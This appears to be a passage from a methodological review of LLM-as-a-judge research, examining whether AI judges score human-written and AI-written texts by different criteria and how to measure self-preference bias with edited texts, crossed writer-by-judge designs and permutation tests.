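Of the results in these studies, this one comes closest to showing a feature whose weight depends on origin. However, Li and colleagues describe the two trends without testing the difference between them, and the words may be used differently in the two groups. Many human papers with these words are about the failures of existing models. The reviewer models scored such papers 0.31 to 0.48 points below papers that proposed new methods, even when official human reviewers had given both the same score. The AI papers followed a template with a method section and results better than earlier methods, so a "limitation" in their abstracts is more likely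 to be a problem that the paper claims to solve. A reviewer could therefore produce both trends by applying one rule to all papers, rewarding solutions and marking down papers that only report problems. That rule would still be unfair to research on risks and failures, whether a human or an AI wrote it. Adding the type of paper to the regression would test this explanation.

Li and colleagues suggest that tone explains the reversal, because the AI abstracts stayed positive however many of these words they contained. But by Li and colleagues' measure, the human abstracts became more positive as the number of these words increased, while their scores fell.

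Another of their results suggests that the reviewer models treat human and AI papers similarly. An LLM revised low-scoring papers in response to the reviews, and the reviewer models scored them again. The scores DeepSeek gave rose by 0.26 points for human papers and 0.28 for AI papers, and Gemini's rose by 0.27 for both. GPT-5.5's rose by 0.30 for human papers and 0.43 for AI papers. A revision changes many features at once, and low scores tend to rise on a second scoring by chance, so the comparison is only rough.

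Other studies split the *agreement* between judges and people. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, used 200 short literary texts in Persian, often a single sentence long, on themes such as love and despair. People had written half of them and GPT-3.5 the other half. Five people and seven LLM judges rated each text on six dimensions. These are the correlations between the judges' scores and people's, averaged over the judges:

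| Dimension | Human texts | AI texts |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fluency | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Creativity | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Modarres and colleagues conclude that judgments of creativity and emotion are more sensitive to who wrote the text, but the drop in creativity, from 0.34 to 0.20, is not much larger than chance would produce. With 100 texts per group, the standard error of this difference is about 0.13 for a single judge. Averaging seven judges reduces the error only partly, because they all rated the same texts.

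Even a real drop in agreement between the judges and people wouldn't show that the judges weigh criteria differently for AI texts. People might be changing their criteria instead, or the AI texts might vary less in creativity than the human ones.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) shows that such a difference can depend on the judge's prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash's quality ratings correlated with people's at 0.63 for human-written replies and 0.00 for LLM-written ones. But Gemini had consistently given the LLM replies the top score, and people's ratings of them were also high and varied little, so the zero correlation is weak evidence that Gemini can't judge the quality of AI writing. When the prompt included more examples, chosen more randomly, the correlation for the same LLM replies rose to 0.66. In one condition, a weaker judge, Llama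 3.1, had a correlation of 0.30 for LLM replies and a negative one for human replies.

### AI images and human sketches

Comparisons of AI and human work can easily confuse the effect of origin with the effects of other differences, as a study of images shows. In *How LLMs See Creativity*, Orwig and Beaty (2026) had six LLMs rate the creativity of 992 images made by DALL-E 3 and 1,500 sketches drawn by people, on a scale of 1 to 5. Every model rated the AI images higher on average than people did (2.67 to 3.63, compared with 2.39) and the sketches lower (1.79 to 2.19, compared with 2.95).

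Orwig and Beaty link this to self-preference and a liking for familiar material, but there are several other explanations. The judging wasn't blind, since the prompts identified the images as AI-generated and the sketches as drawn by people. Only the sketch prompt included an instruction to focus on the originality of the idea and not on artistic quality. The human scores were also produced differently. Each AI image's score was the average of three raters' scores. About 50 people rated each sketch, and the researchers used a statistical model to convert the ratings into scores, which they then rescaled to run from 1 to 5. The rescaling may partly explain why people's average for the sketches is so close to the middle of the scale.

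The same feature can also mean different things in the AI images and the sketches. Orwig and Beaty measured edge density, the share of an image's pixels where brightness changes sharply. Its correlation with people's creativity ratings was 0.17 for the AI images and 0.64 for the sketches. The correlations probably differ because more edges in a line drawing mean that the person drew more, while DALL-E fills in the whole picture whatever the idea, so edges there may reflect little more than texture. If an LLM judge's ratings had shown the same gap, it could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the judge used different criteria for AI and human work.

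People's ratings are the right baseline for the judge's. The published correlations imply that Gemini 3 Flash's ratings of the human sketches correlated with edge density at about 0.47, compared with 0.64 for people's ratings. This judge therefore seems to have followed visual complexity in those sketches less closely than people did.

In their written reasoning, the models also discussed visual quality more for the AI images (about 12% of sentences) than for the sketches (3%). But they had been told to ignore artistic quality in the sketches, so this difference is expected. A fairer comparison would have people and an image model draw the same subjects in the same medium, and give the judge the same instructions for both.

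### How far this is from a direct test

A direct test would apply the interaction model to an LLM judge's scores for unlabelled human and AI texts. No published test seems to do this, whether on essays, arguments, poems, counselling replies or reviews.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* includes a regression with an interaction between a reply's origin and its place in the conversation. Ratings of human-written replies rose as the conversations went on, and the trend for LLM-written replies was significantly less positive. This doesn't show that judges apply different criteria, because a reply's place in the conversation isn't a quality that a judge rewards, and LLM replies may get worse, relative to human ones, in long conversations.

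*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) uses five datasets of human and AI stories to estimate how much each reader's preferences depend on features of the text. It finds that AI stories do well with readers who prefer the features those stories have. It gives each reader a single set of weights for both kinds of story, so it doesn't test whether readers weigh features differently in human and AI stories. The same analysis could be run on LLM judges, with an added check of whether separate weights for human and AI stories predict their choices better.

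*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) may already provide suitable data. LLM judges rated a human reply and nine models' replies in each of 1,000 counselling conversations on seven attributes. Three experts with psychiatric training rated the replies in the same conversations. The human and AI replies answer the same messages, and the experts' ratings make it possible to test whether the judges' weighting of the attributes changes between human and AI replies more than the experts' does.

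The dataset would also be large enough. For estimating a difference in weight, 1,000 human and 9,000 AI replies give about as much precision as 3,600 texts split equally. Detecting a difference of 0.1 took about 1,400 texts under the assumptions in the earlier sample-size example. Precision could be lower, since replies to the same conversation share some of their errors. Someone would also have to measure features such as length, warmth and specific advice.

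## Rewriting texts to find what drives the score

Suppose someone ran the interaction model on those counselling replies and found that length had a larger weight in the AI ones. The longer AI replies might also be warmer or give more specific advice, so the larger weight could reflect those qualities rather than length. Editing the replies tests the effect of length more directly. If researchers shorten a reply without changing its advice or tone and the judge's score falls, advice and tone can't explain the fall.

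*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to measure how length affects the scores that reward models give a language model's answers during training. The simple way is to subtract the average score of short answers from that of long ones. The other is to have GPT-4o rewrite each answer to change only its length. For several leading reward models, the simple method gave a much larger effect of length than the rewrites did. Some of the apparent bias towards length may therefore come from the texts that researchers happened to compare.

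Editing would also show that the judge gives originality equal weight in the earlier example, where it seemed to count for less in AI texts only because original AI texts were less clear. If an editor made an AI text one point more original and kept it equally clear, its score would rise by 0.5, as a human text's would. This test doesn't require measuring clarity, as long as the editor keeps it the same.

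### Crossing the edit with origin

To find out whether a feature's weight depends on origin, researchers need human and AI texts, each in an original and an edited version. Suppose they remove 50 words of detail from every text and the judge gives these average scores:

| | Original | Shortened | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts | 6.5 | 6.1 | −0.4 |
| AI texts | 7.2 | 6.4 | −0.8 |

The difference between the two changes is

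(6.4 − 7.2) − (6.1 − 6.5) = −0.4

The same cut lowers the scores of AI texts twice as much as those of human texts, so the judge gives detail twice as much weight in AI texts. The 0.7-point gap between the original texts doesn't affect this result. Comparing each text with its own edited version also cancels out differences in topic and skill between texts, which usually makes the estimate more precise.

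Score ceilings and nonlinear scoring rules can still make the results misleading. Reber and colleagues also found that a property's effect can depend on whether the rewriter adds or removes it. It is therefore safer to lengthen short texts as well as shorten long ones, for both AI-written and human-written texts.

A real difference can also have more than one explanation. The judge might reward detail more in any text without spelling errors, and AI texts have fewer errors. Repeating the test with errors added to the AI texts would show whether this is the reason. Blind human ratings of all four versions would show whether people respond to the cut as the judge does.

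### Cutting answers down to the core idea

*The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) came close to this design. It used the Alternate Uses Task, a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of a common object. Working in Italian, 81 psychology students had three minutes each to name uses for a shoe and a fork, and 81 separate ChatGPT-4o chats got the same instructions. This produced 4,813 valid answers, 1,265 from students and 3,548 from ChatGPT-4o.

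Two trained people scored the originality of every answer from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written it. Three automatic raters also scored the answers: OCSAI and CLAUS, which are language models trained on people's scores for this task, and ChatGPT-4o itself, which had the same instructions as the human raters. Separately for each rater, the team split the students into a more creative and a less creative half by their average originality.

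The human raters put the more creative students first (2.11), then ChatGPT-4o (1.99) and then the less creative students (1.96). All three automatic raters put ChatGPT-4o first. The team then cut each answer to its core idea, and the automatic raters scored the answers again. These are the averages before and after the cut:

| Rater | ChatGPT-4o's answers | More creative students | Less creative students |
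|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 3.49 → 2.06 | 3.07 → 2.78 | 2.37 → 2.04 |
| CLAUS | 3.31 → 3.02 | 3.09 → 3.10 | 2.96 → 2.95 |
| OCSAI | 2.87 → 2.77 | 2.70 → 2.80 | 2.62 → 2.46 |

After the cut, all three raters ranked the more creative students first, though with OCSAI the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.051). By the definitions used here, the original pattern is an AI-text preference, because OCSAI and CLAUS preferred text written by another model. Domanti and colleagues call it self-preference.

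The ChatGPT-4o rater's scores changed most, falling on average by 1.43 points for AI answers, 0.29 for the more creative students and 0.33 for the less creative ones. Cutting the elaboration probably removed more text from the AI answers, so the larger drop does not necessarily mean that this judge gives elaboration four or five times as much weight in them.

Domanti and colleagues quote an AI answer from an earlier study. The answer proposes turning a shoe into a portable Zen garden and describes the sand, the pebbles and a rake made of toothpicks. Cutting it to the core idea removes 26 of its 29 words, whereas cutting a student's "as small bag" to "small bag" removes one.

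The falls in score need to be compared per unit of text removed. Suppose the cut took 15 words from the average AI answer and 3 from the average answer by a more creative student. The score would then have fallen by about 0.1 points per word in both groups, as expected from a judge that applies a single rule. If the cut took 5 words and 3 words, the falls would be 0.29 and 0.10 points per word, and elaboration would seem to count about three times as much in AI answers. The averages can't distinguish these cases, but the team published the answers, so someone could count the words.

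Words may also be the wrong unit, since some add to the idea and others don't. The toothpick rake is arguably part of what makes the Zen garden original, so a judge that scored only ideas would lower its score if a rewrite cut the rake. It would not lower its score if the rewrite cut the answer's closing line about instant relaxation, which is padding.

The human raters never scored the core ideas, so nobody knows whether people would have lowered their scores as well. There is some reason to think they wouldn't. *Can AI Enhance its Creativity to Beat Humans?* (2024) found that human evaluators gave lower originality scores to longer answers on the same kind of task, though this is a correlation and not the result of editing the answers. The human ratings that Domanti and colleagues do have are also an insensitive baseline, since 94% of them were a 2.

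### Does the AI advantage survive?

Three other studies tried to remove the effect of elaboration, and they seem to disagree. *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which Min Tang and colleagues had 202 university students in Germany work with another person, with ChatGPT or with Google. Trained human judges rated the human pairs' ideas as the most original, but the automatic rater, which was OCSAI according to Domanti and colleagues, preferred the ideas students had produced with ChatGPT. When Tang's team controlled for the number of characters in each answer, ChatGPT's advantage disappeared according to Dolan, but shrank significantly according to Domanti and colleagues.

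Domanti and colleagues summarise a 2025 study in which Arora and colleagues had OCSAI score only the core ideas of answers by ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0. OCSAI still rated them more original than students' answers.

Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban, in *AI is Misled by GenAI*, reworded the answers of seven models to be less wordy but keep the core ideas, and compared them with answers by 30 people. They scored the answers with OCSAI, CLAUS and two tools that measure how far an answer's meaning is from the object. The AI answers led by a median of 1.46 standard deviations before the rewording and 0.80 after it, so the rewording removed a little under half of the advantage.

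Much of the disagreement comes from which people the researchers compared with the AI. Domanti and colleagues compared all of ChatGPT-4o's answers with those of the better half of the students, and each automatic rater's own scores decided who was in that half. The better half of almost any group will do well in such a comparison. If the two halves gave equally many answers, the averages for all students are easy to work out:

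| Rater | AI lead over all students, full answers | AI lead, core ideas |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.77 | −0.35 |
| CLAUS | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| OCSAI | 0.21 | 0.14 |

When OCSAI rated the answers, the AI kept about two-thirds of its lead over the average student. This is consistent with the results of Arora and colleagues, who used the same rater and did not divide the students into groups. The AI advantage reversed only when ChatGPT-4o was the rater, and none of the other three studies used a general-purpose chatbot as a judge.

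The studies also removed different things. Tang's team adjusted the scores statistically instead of editing the texts, so the adjustment also removed any real advantage of longer ideas that were better developed. Urban and colleagues kept more than the core idea of each answer, which may be why more of the advantage remained. The human answers also differed between studies. In Domanti and colleagues' study, students spoke their answers under time pressure while ChatGPT-4o wrote, so some of the difference in elaboration came from how the team collected the answers.

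The four studies show that wordiness accounts for a good part of the AI advantage on this task, but none of them can show whether judges weight elaboration differently in AI answers than in human ones. They are less informative about longer texts, because an answer of a few words has room for little besides the idea.

### Polishing human texts

Researchers can also give human texts an AI style. Li and colleagues had an LLM polish human papers, which raised the papers' scores.

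The effect can be much larger when the judge chooses between two versions. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) collected 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common, and had models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 write new versions of each. The same models then compared their own versions with the human ones. The measured preference for the model's version ranged from 67% to 82% across the major models, even with controls for content quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés.

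GPT-4o had one of the strongest preferences for its own résumés over human-written ones, but it did not consistently prefer them to those of other models. This looks more like a general preference for AI-written résumés than for its own.

These experiments show that style can change a score while the facts about a paper or candidate stay the same. They don't show whether the judge weights any feature differently in AI and human texts, because they edit only the human texts. To test that, researchers would also have to rewrite AI texts in a human style and compare the two changes in score.

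Polishing can also change a text's content. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) includes an example in which an LLM, asked only to polish a human-written review, added new information. The prompt did not explicitly tell the model to preserve the content. If polishing adds information to an essay, a higher score may fairly reflect a better essay.

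### Hiding the author's style

If a judge favours texts because it recognises their style, disguising the style should reduce the preference. Most such experiments study a judge's preference for its own answers over another model's, but the method would work equally well for AI and human texts.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, used multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Two models each chose an option and explained the choice, and a judge picked the better answer. In the important cases, the judge was one of those two models, and its own answer was wrong while the other model's was right. Picking its own answer is then a mistake, so no separate measure of quality is needed. Across about 6,700 such cases, judges were more likely to pick their own wrong answer when they identified it as their own (a correlation of 0.63).

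For the first disguise, a model that was not one of the judges replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. All the judges then picked the right answer more often. Mistral Small's accuracy in these cases rose from 27% to 34%, Kimi K2's from 29% to 32% and GLM-4.5-Air's from 61% to 64%. These gains are small, and Mistral Small and Kimi K2 still preferred their own wrong answer about two times in three.

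The disguise can also make a judge less accurate, because a judge's preference for its own answer is sometimes correct. When Mahbub and Feng included the cases in which the judge's answer was right, the disguise raised overall accuracy for six of nine judges and lowered it for the other three.

Mahbub and Feng tried a stronger disguise, having the judge paraphrase the other model's answer so that both answers would be in the judge's own style. Judges then recognised their own answers more often and preferred them more. Mahbub and Feng's explanation is that without a difference in style, the judge picks the answer it agrees with, which is the option it chose itself. On this explanation, the bias comes from misunderstanding the story rather than preferring a style, so rewording the answers can't remove it.

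The researchers also swapped the explanations, so that each model's option came with an explanation written by the other model. The three larger judges became more likely to accept the other model's correct option when it came with their own explanation. Style therefore affected these judges' decisions even when it favored the other model's option over their own.

Putting both texts into a new style works better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had a third model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite the answers of two Llama models in the same "attractive" style. They measured self-preference as

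(judge's win rate for its own answers) − (win rate that other strong models give those answers)

The rewriting reduced this by about 60% for both Llama models, from 3.3 to 1.4 percentage points for the larger and from 18.7 to 7.2 for the smaller. The reference here comes from other LLMs, which might share a bias. In a separate check on 100 pairs, the panel of strong models picked the same winner as human annotators 74% of the time.

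Two differences between the studies may explain why one kind of rewriting helped and the other did harm. Chen and colleagues had a third party rewrite both answers, whereas Mahbub and Feng had the judge rewrite only the competing answer. Chen and colleagues also used open-ended requests, where the judge has not already chosen an option that it might then favor. Their result is also consistent with Chae and colleagues' blind experiment, which found no self-preference when the judges saw no model's prose.

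### Marks that the rewriter leaves

The main objection to all these experiments is that a model rewriting a text rarely changes only one thing. It may also correct spelling, add information, or introduce its own style, and the judge may be responding to any of these changes.

Reber and colleagues used film reviews to demonstrate the problem. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then tested how much the first letter affected a reward model's score. It should have no effect. When GPT-4o rewrote one such review to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the two versions would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

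Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. GPT-4o turned the corrected review back into one that began with a vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer:

effect = (score after two rewrites) − (score after one rewrite) = −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

Both versions have been through the rewriter, so the effects of rewriting itself cancel out. The estimate stayed close to zero however many typos the team added, while the errors in the simple comparison and the single rewrite kept growing. The method costs only about $60 for 25,000 reviews.

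Rewriting twice gives the right answer if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and add a fixed amount to the score without changing the effect of the property under study. The second condition is a serious problem when testing whether a judge weights properties differently in AI and human texts. One likely side effect is an AI style, and the hypothesis is that a property such as detail has a different weight in a text with that style. After two rewrites, the human texts may look like AI texts to the judge. It would then weight detail the same way in both groups, and the test would show no difference even if the judge does treat untouched human texts differently.

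Edits that add no AI prose avoid this. People can do the rewriting, or the researchers can restrict themselves to deletions, as Domanti and colleagues mostly did. For large samples that need a model, several checks are available:

- Use a rewriter that is not the judge, and repeat the test with a second rewriter.
- Have people compare the versions blind. Mahbub and Feng hired 30 annotators to compare 500 answers with their two-synonym versions, and they saw no difference in quality.
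- Have judges with no stake score the same edits. In Mahbub and Feng's study, judges reacted much less to the synonyms when other models had written both answers.
- Check the content directly. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* had Gemini look for new technical information in each polished review, and compared its answers with those of two people.

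Researchers can check rewrites of computer code most strictly, because they can run the code, which they can't do with essays. Mahbub and Feng had a model restyle faulty programs, and kept only the versions whose output matched the original's in every test. When Llama 3.3 70B compared its own faulty programs with GPT-4o's correct ones, it picked the correct program 39% of the time before the restyling and 50% after.

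Researchers can also test the effect of the rewriter's style. They could have a person add two supporting examples to a copy of each human essay, then have a model polish both versions without changing the content. Suppose the examples add 0.8 points to the unpolished essays and 0.4 to the polished ones. The ideas and authors are the same in both comparisons, so the polish must have changed how much credit the judge gives the examples. Having a human copy-edit the same essays would help explain why. If the examples also add 0.4 points after copy-editing, the judge probably gives less credit for examples in any fluent essay. If they still add 0.8, something particular to the model's style is responsible, and it becomes much more likely that the judge treats that style as a sign of AI authorship.

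## A model's own text compared with other models' text

A judge that gives extra credit for AI style might give it to every model's text or only to text from its own model. If judges favour every model's text, a company that screens applications with Claude puts applicants who wrote without AI at a disadvantage. If each judge favours only its own model's text, the company also puts applicants who used ChatGPT at a disadvantage.

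### The writer-by-judge table

To separate the two preferences, researchers can have the same models both write and judge. Suppose three models each describe a set of products. Each model then chooses, for every product, between an AI description and one by a person. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI description:

| Writer | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 86% | 75% | 70% |
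| Model B | 70% | 71% | 60% |
| Model C | 60% | 55% | 56% |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, holds the cases in which a model judged its own text. Model A seems to favour itself, since it chose its own descriptions 86% of the time and the other models' 70% and 60%. Model C seems to dislike its own. In fact both have the same self-preference. I built the table from this formula:

share = mean + writer effect + judge effect + own-text premium

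The writer effect is how much more often judges in general choose a given model's text (here +10 points for A, 0 for B and −10 for C). The judge effect is how much more often a given judge chooses AI text, whichever model wrote it (+5 for A, 0 for B and −5 for C). The mean is 65%, and the own-text premium adds 6 points only when a judge evaluates its own text. Judge A therefore chooses its own text 65 + 10 + 5 + 6 = 86% of the time, and judge C chooses its own 65 − 10 − 5 + 6 = 56% of the time.

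In a complete table, the premium is the average of the diagonal minus the average of the other cells, here 71 − 65 = 6. Every writer and every judge appears once on the diagonal, and all appear equally often off it, so their effects cancel.

### Products, papers and films

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known data of this kind. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) wrote descriptions of 109 products, abstracts for 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. Each model chose between an AI text and a human text about the same item, with each pair shown in both orders and without labels. For comparison, 13 research assistants, six per dataset, made the same kind of choice for texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

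| | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The models chose AI product descriptions far more often than people did. If people's choices are a fair measure of quality, the models prefer AI text beyond what its quality explains. Six raters per dataset is a small baseline, but the 53-point gap for GPT-4's descriptions is hard to attribute to a few unusual raters.

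The evidence is weaker for films. There was no gap for GPT-3.5's summaries, and the models wrote the summaries from only a title and year, so the AI and human versions may have differed in content as well as style. For products, the models worked from a list of features GPT-4 had extracted from the human description.

Laurito and colleagues focused on AI text in general. In October 2026, Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used their 21,828 valid choices to estimate the own-text premium:

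| | Own text | Other models' text | Premium (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 | −2.6 to 5.3 |
| Papers | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 | −4.6 to 2.7 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 | −1.3 to 12.1 |
| All three | | | +1.9 | −0.8 to 4.6 |

With all three datasets combined, the design had an 80% chance of detecting a premium of 3.4 points and would probably have missed a smaller one. On products, each model judge chose the AI text 26 to 59 points more often than people did, so any premium there is small compared with the judges' shared preference for AI text.

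The comparison is less clear for films. The estimated premium is 5.4 points, about as large as the average gap between models and people. That gap is 12 points for GPT-4's summaries and −1 for GPT-3.5's. A premium would have to be at least 8.5 points to show up reliably in the film data alone.

The premium is also an average over five judges, so it doesn't rule out self-preference in a particular model. If one judge favours its own text by 10 points and another marks its own down by 10, the two effects cancel out. None of the five models is recent. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a business interest in the question, but the underlying data are public.

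### Why thousands of choices are not thousands of tests

Żatuchin used a permutation test to check whether the premium could be due to chance. Five writers can be matched one to one with five judges in 120 ways, and only one of these, the true matching, pairs every model with itself. For each matching, Żatuchin calculated the premium as the average of the five matched cells minus the average of the other 20. If judges treat their own text like any other model's, the true matching's premium should not be unusually large. Across the three datasets, 17 of the 120 matchings gave a premium at least as large as the true one, so p = 17/120 = 0.14. With three models there are only six matchings, so p cannot fall below 1/6.

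A regression on the individual choices, by contrast, puts the combined premium almost four standard errors above zero. This is weaker evidence than it would normally be, because the choices in one cell share the quirks of one writer and one judge. When Laurito and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on GPT-4's film summaries several times, it chose the AI version in 54%, 66% and 70% of valid choices. Adding more choices within a run doesn't average out a shift that affects the whole run.

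Overall, the variance across cells was about four times what independent choices would produce, which roughly doubles the standard error. The premium would then be about two standard errors above zero, which is borderline. The film dataset, which had the largest premium, also supplied more than half of the choices and so dominated that regression. Weighting the datasets equally on the same log-odds scale reduces the estimate from 0.135 to 0.049 (p = 0.27).

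The standard error of the premium shows what a better study would need:

standard error = √[(s² + p(1 − p)/n) / (k − 1)]

Here *k* is the number of models, *n* the number of choices per cell, *p* the typical share and *s* the variation between cells that more choices can't remove. With Żatuchin's estimate of 3.7 points for *s*, a share of 70%, five models and 200 choices per cell, the standard error is 2.5 points. Collecting 3,000 choices per cell would reduce it to 1.9 points but require 75,000 choices in total. Using eight models and 200 choices per cell would also reduce it to 1.9 points, with 12,800 choices in total.

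The order of the two texts can also distort the result for one model on one type of text. Llama 3.1 70B seemed to choose its own product descriptions 19.5 points less often than other models', but this was because it picked by position more often when its own text was in the pair. On items where it made the same choice in both orders, it chose its own descriptions 1.9 points more often.

### Studies that find self-preference

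In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 judges on answers to 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored every answer, and the team kept pairs whose scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. The team then measured how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, and subtracted a baseline calculated from pairs of other models' answers.

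Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three favoured neither. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%.

Yang and colleagues' baseline can't remove general preferences for a style, though they intended it to. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the designated target, so the baseline is about half the share of pairs in which the judge chooses consistently, whatever style it prefers. It corrects for judges that pick by position, but if every judge liked LongCat's style, LongCat would still appear to favour itself. The writer effect in the crossed design removes this problem, as does Chen and colleagues' measure, which subtracts the win rate that other judges give the same answers.

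Human ratings offer another way to control for quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and score one another's answers, and had three trained people rate each answer on six dimensions. They fitted this model, here without its adjustments for dimension and for related models:

judge's score = judge effect + b × (human score) + own-text premium + error

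Suppose *b* is 0.8 and the premium is 0.25. An answer that people rated 0.5 would get 0.4 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did. In the study, the premium was positive for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for two older Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B.

This statistical model has no writer effect, so it works only if the human scores capture everything that legitimately makes an answer better. If people overlooked a strength of GPT-4o's answers that all the judges rewarded, that reward would be counted as GPT-4o's self-preference. Because every model judged every other model's answers, researchers could add writer effects and check whether the premiums remain.

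Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria a computer can check, such as whether a text contains no commas or a program passes a test. They measured how often a judge wrongly marked a failed criterion as met, and divided the rate for its own output by the rate for unrelated models' output. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On instructions about text, 11 of 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only two had a ratio significantly above 1.

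On programming tests, GPT-5's ratio was 20, but this compares two small error rates, since 97% of its verdicts were right. GPT-5's failures may also be subtler than those of weaker models. The ratio was still between 5 and 12 when Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one other strong model at a time, on tests that both models' programs had failed.

However, GPT-5 may not have been responding to its own style. If it misunderstood a problem when it wrote the program, it may have made the same mistake when it judged the program. Mahbub and Feng proposed this kind of explanation for judges that preferred their own wrong answers about stories.

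The same explanation could apply to image captions. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), 12 models captioned 4,500 images and scored all the captions. After adjusting for writers and judges, the team found that all 12 favored their own captions. A model that mistakenly detects a dog in an image will mention it in the caption, and may then judge that caption accurate. The size of the preference is unclear because the adjustment replaced points with standard deviations, which makes even a tiny preference look large if the other judges agree closely.

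Żatuchin also applied the permutation test to a four-model table from a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, in which models answered questions using one retrieved passage and one AI-written passage. The premium for a model's own passage was 14.8 points, with p = 1/24, the lowest value possible with four models. There too, a model's own passage repeated the answer the model already had. In Laurito and colleagues' product experiment, the judge had no prior answer, and the premium was close to zero.

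### Comparing one wrong answer with another

A judge that can't solve a problem will often fail to recognise the right answer, no matter who wrote the wrong one. Roytburg and colleagues measured how much of the reported self-preference this explains. In cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, they recorded the probability that the judge voted for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer to the same question, also worse than the reference, and recorded the probability that the judge voted for that one. The difference between the two probabilities is the judge's extra preference for its own answer.

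| Judge and task | Probability of voting for its own worse answer | Extra preference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 35.5% | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 30.6% | −5.1 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

Over 37,448 pairs, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had reported. Self-preference remained statistically significant in about half of the experiments. As the table shows, the amount left varies by judge, with some showing none and others still favouring their own wrong answers by about 20 points.

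The larger judges tended to keep more of the effect. They may recognise their own text better, or their wrong answers may be more persuasive than the replacements. Roytburg and colleagues found that the judges and the models that supplied the replacements had similar overall win rates, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out for individual answers. Votes from other judges on the same two wrong answers would supply the missing estimate of the writer effect.

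### Do judges like what they find predictable?

An older explanation links self-preference to a tendency that models share. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) proposed that judges favour predictable text, whoever wrote it. A model's own text usually has low perplexity, meaning that the model can easily predict it.

One study had GPT-4 judge pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred another model's. This 52-point difference may overstate the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 comparisons, so the other 278 probably include many close calls and mistakes.

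Wataoka and colleagues could measure perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is to a model, for six open models used as judges. Most of the six chose the more predictable answer more often than people did. When the team compared pairs with the same difference in perplexity, four of the six were about as likely to choose an answer whether they or another model had written it. These judges seemed to favour their own answers only because those answers were predictable. The team could not run this test on GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, and the six open models are weak by current standards.

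Later evidence suggests that predictability is only part of the explanation. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a judge's choices between answers in different languages correlated only weakly with the difference in perplexity, at about −0.3 to −0.4. Even at equal perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

Pombal and colleagues tested nine open judges on the outputs most predictable to each judge. The self-preference ratio was 0.94 for instructions about text and 1.03 for medical answers, but still 1.48 for programs. For programs, it was 1.88 when the judge recognised its own output and 0.72 when it didn't. A program that follows the judge's own reasoning may also look like its own, so the judge could both recognise the program and share the misunderstanding behind it.

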